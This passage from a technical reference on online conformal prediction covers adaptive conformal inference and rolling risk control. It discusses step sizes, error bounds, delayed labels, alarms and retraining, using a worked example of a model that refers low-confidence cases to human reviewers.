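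Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Its miss rate over two-year windows varied about as much as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Keeping the nominal rate fixed clearly failed on the four stocks they chose to show, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method did much worse when they stopped dividing the forecast errors by the predicted volatility. The long-run guarantee holds for any measure of error, but performance over shorter periods depends on choosing one that stays fairly stable.

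### Rolling risk control

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extend the method to any bounded loss. With $\theta_t$ for a setting that makes the system more cautious as it increases, $l_t$ for the loss and $r$ for the target, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma(l_t - r).$$

The proof is nearly the same. The loss has to be below $r$ when the system is fully cautious, which stops $\theta_t$ from rising forever. If the loss is also above $r$ when the system is least cautious, the average loss converges to $r$. Without that second condition, the team still gets the upper limit it needs on the average loss.

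In the earlier referral example, the model passes a case to a person when its confidence is below the threshold, here $\theta_t$, and the target is 0.1%. The threshold can't rise above $1+\gamma$, so the number of errors in $T$ decisions is at most

$$rT + \frac{1+\gamma-\theta_1}{\gamma}.$$

With a starting threshold of 0.5 and a step size of 0.005, the second term is 101. The limit for the first 10,000 decisions is 111 errors, well above the 20 the model made without referring anything. After a million decisions the limit is 1,101 errors, which is close to the target rate. A step size of 0.1 reduces the second term to 6, but each error then raises the threshold by 0.1, and the threshold takes about 1,000 decisions without an error to come back down.

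This calculation assumes that cases referred to reviewers produce no errors. If reviewers get 0.2% of those cases wrong and the team counts these errors, the team can't rely on any threshold to meet a target of 0.1%.

The method can also control several risks at once. In one experiment, Feldman and colleagues estimated the distance to objects in road images, with an interval for each pixel. They set a target of 20% for the share of pixels whose interval missed the true distance. The method met this target, but in 17% of images the intervals covered no more than 60% of the pixels at the centre. When they also set a 10% limit on the share of such images, that share fell to 9.9%. Overall coverage rose from 80% of pixels to about 86%, which was more than the first target required.

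### Faster reactions and shorter periods

The best step size depends on how fast the data are changing, which the team doesn't know. Feldman and colleagues keep the step size fixed but let the width of the intervals respond more strongly when recent errors are large. On five datasets, including electricity use and traffic, this gave narrower intervals and shorter runs of misses. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) describes several other approaches. Some combine predictors with different step sizes, and others use betting to avoid choosing one. Conformal PID control, which borrows from engineering, adds a correction for accumulated errors and a forecast of the next threshold.

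Gibbs and Candès returned to the problem in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), their later method gives a guarantee for every interval of a chosen length, but it needs some smoothness in the data and its long-run average can be slightly off target. According to the same paper, a 2023 method by Bhatnagar and colleagues gives a guarantee for intervals of every length at once. Gui and colleagues caution that these methods limit regret, which measures how much worse the thresholds did than the best fixed threshold in hindsight, and that low regret doesn't by itself imply the right miss rate.

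Two papers from November 2026 study how much a strict guarantee worsens performance when the data are stable. Gui and colleagues note that even a perfect predictor has lucky and unlucky runs. If it misses each time with probability 10%, its number of misses after a million rounds will typically differ from 100,000 by about 300. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.005 allows a difference of at most 181, so it has to keep correcting for chance variation. Gui and colleagues prove that a limit on this difference requires little departure from the ideal sets if the limit grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, and that any tighter limit forces the method away from those sets more often.

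Gui and colleagues' method uses ordinary conformal prediction until the next outcome could break the limit. It then returns every possible answer to prevent a miss, or an empty set to force one, though a team that only wants to limit errors has no reason to force a miss. In simulations of 250,000 rounds with stable data, the method stayed closer to the ideal sets than adaptive conformal inference did with the same guarantee. The researchers leave open how to keep such a strict guarantee while adapting well to drift. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) handles drift by detecting changes and recalibrating, but it assumes independent data and doesn't guarantee the average miss rate on every sequence.

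*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) considers a quota that the system may never exceed, even briefly. With a limit of 10%, the first nine sets must contain every possible answer, because a single miss among them would push the miss rate above 10%. For stable data, and under some conditions on how set size relates to the miss rate, the smallest possible total of extra set size by a date fixed in advance grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so the average extra size per round shrinks towards zero. A lower limit makes the initial period longer, and at 0.1% the example team would have to refer its first 999 cases.

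### Meeting the target without being useful

A system can meet a long-run error target with uninformative sets. If it repeatedly returns every possible answer nine times and then an empty set, it misses exactly 10% of the time. Adaptive conformal inference behaves much like this if the step size is too large. With a step size of 1, the gap between the actual and target miss rates after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.02 percentage points, compared with the earlier 1.8. But a miss at a nominal rate of 10% lowers that nominal rate to −80%, so the method returns every possible answer for at least the next eight rounds. A team that chose its step size by the bound alone would therefore pick the version that behaves worst.

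Errors can also cluster. When Feldman and colleagues controlled only the average miss rate on their five datasets, misses tended to occur in runs. To fix this, they used the number of consecutive misses so far as the loss. A perfect predictor with a 10% miss rate has an average count of 1/9, so they set that as the target. The method met this target, and the miss rate stayed valid too, since the count is at least 1 whenever there is a miss. Even Liu's strict quota doesn't prevent clusters. After 10,000 decisions without an error, a quota of 0.1% permits ten errors in a row.

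The average error rate can also hide a high error rate within one group, such as people with hard cases. Some later methods guarantee the average error rate within each group, and the team could give hard cases their own threshold. That threshold would adjust slowly, because only one case in fifty is hard.

None of this limits the probability that the next decision is wrong. Gibbs and Candès derive a result for a single moment, but it assumes that a hidden state drives changes in the data and that the method has been running for a long time. Even with no drift, an ideal measure of error and a step size of 0.005, their result allows the miss probability to differ from the target by a root mean square of 5 percentage points. That is large for a target of 10% and makes the result useless for a target of 0.1%.

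When mistakes are small and numerous, the long-run average may still be the right thing to control. A company that pays for each wrongly settled claim cares about the yearly total, and this is the only method in this reference that limits that total without an assumption about the data. But the method is unsuitable for a failure that can't be undone, because it becomes more cautious only after the failure. Under Liu's quota, a tolerance of one in a million would require people to decide the first 999,999 cases. The team could instead use near misses as the loss, but this helps only if near misses become more common before the serious failure.

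### When labels arrive late

The original method needs a label after every round, and Gibbs and Candès name delayed labels as an open problem. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the case where each label arrives a fixed number of rounds late. With a delay of ten rounds, the 11th setting depends on the first outcome, the 12th on the second, and so on, so the method splits into ten separate sequences. Applying the earlier bound to each sequence multiplies the allowed gap by ten, to 18 points instead of 1.8 after 10,000 rounds. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of split for a method that chooses which labels to request.

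El Halabi and Brandt argue that the effect of a delay depends mainly on its length relative to how long past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when each forecast error depended directly on the previous one. It explained less when the size of the errors varied over time or the process switched between regimes.

A system can also update a single threshold whenever a label arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves guarantees for this approach in which the terms for a single update grow in proportion to the longest delay, because the system may make many more errors before the label for the first one arrives. Tracking every pending case can also be a problem, and *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies which cases to follow and for how long.

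### After an alarm or a lasting rise in caution

Timans and colleagues interpret rolling risk control as a sequential test in which evidence adjusts the threshold instead of raising an alarm. The threshold therefore reflects past errors. With a step size of 0.005, a rise in the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 means that the model has made 60 more errors over that period than the target allows. Using the threshold as an alarm has no stated false-alarm rate, so the team should also run a monitoring test that has one.

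A threshold that keeps rising suggests that extra caution isn't removing the errors. This would happen if a new rule reversed the right answer to claims that the model decides with high confidence. The threshold would have to rise above the model's confidence in almost every ordinary claim before it caught the affected ones, so people would end up handling most of the claims. Timans and colleagues conclude that the model needs a more substantial update if every threshold fails, but they leave how to update it safely to later work.

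The team should first restrict the model's use, because this limits harm before anyone knows the cause. It can send the affected type of case to people, or all cases if it can't identify the type. It should then label a random sample of recent cases, including those the model referred to people, since the cases the model decided itself are not representative of the traffic. The sample may show that the world has changed, that a data feed has broken, or that reviewers have become stricter. Retraining would be the wrong response to the last two. If the team repairs the feed and can show that the old conditions have returned, the old model's record becomes relevant again.

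### Why a retrained model needs a new record

The old model's error bound doesn't automatically apply to a retrained model, which may be wrong on different cases. Even when an update is probably an improvement, a team can carry over only part of the old record, as the discussion of software updates showed.

The team could run the new model on the old log, but the alarm was evidence that the traffic has changed, so the old cases may no longer represent it. The recent cases do represent it, but the team wants them for retraining, and a model's error rate on its own training data is usually lower than its error rate on new cases. The team therefore has to set aside some recent cases at random before it retrains, and must not use them to choose between candidate models.

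Suppose the team labels 5,000 recent cases and sets aside 1,000 of them to test the new model. If the model gets all 1,000 right, the 95% upper bound on its risk is 0.30%, slightly worse than the old model's 0.29%. One error raises the bound to 0.47%. To show that the risk is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 cases without an error, and it may have to keep restrictions in place until then.

A fall in errors after retraining is weak evidence that the retraining worked. Teams tend to retrain after a bad month, and bad months are often partly bad luck, so the next month would probably have fewer errors anyway. Running the old and new models on the same new cases gives a fairer comparison.

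With rolling risk control, by contrast, the team can retrain as often as it likes, because Feldman and colleagues prove their guarantee for any sequence of models. The long-run average error rate still meets the target as long as the team carries the threshold over to each new model. Each time it instead resets the threshold to 0.5, it allows up to 101 more errors. But the old threshold may be a poor starting point, since a confidence of 0.8 may mean something different in the new model. Restarting at 1 allows only one extra error, but with a step size of 0.005 and a target of 0.1%, the threshold then takes 100,000 decisions without an error to fall to 0.5.

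Frequent restarts also weaken the confidence bounds. To have 95% confidence that the bounds on ten successive models all hold, we need a Bonferroni correction, which raises the upper bound on the error rate of a model with 1,000 cases and no errors from 0.30% to 0.53%.
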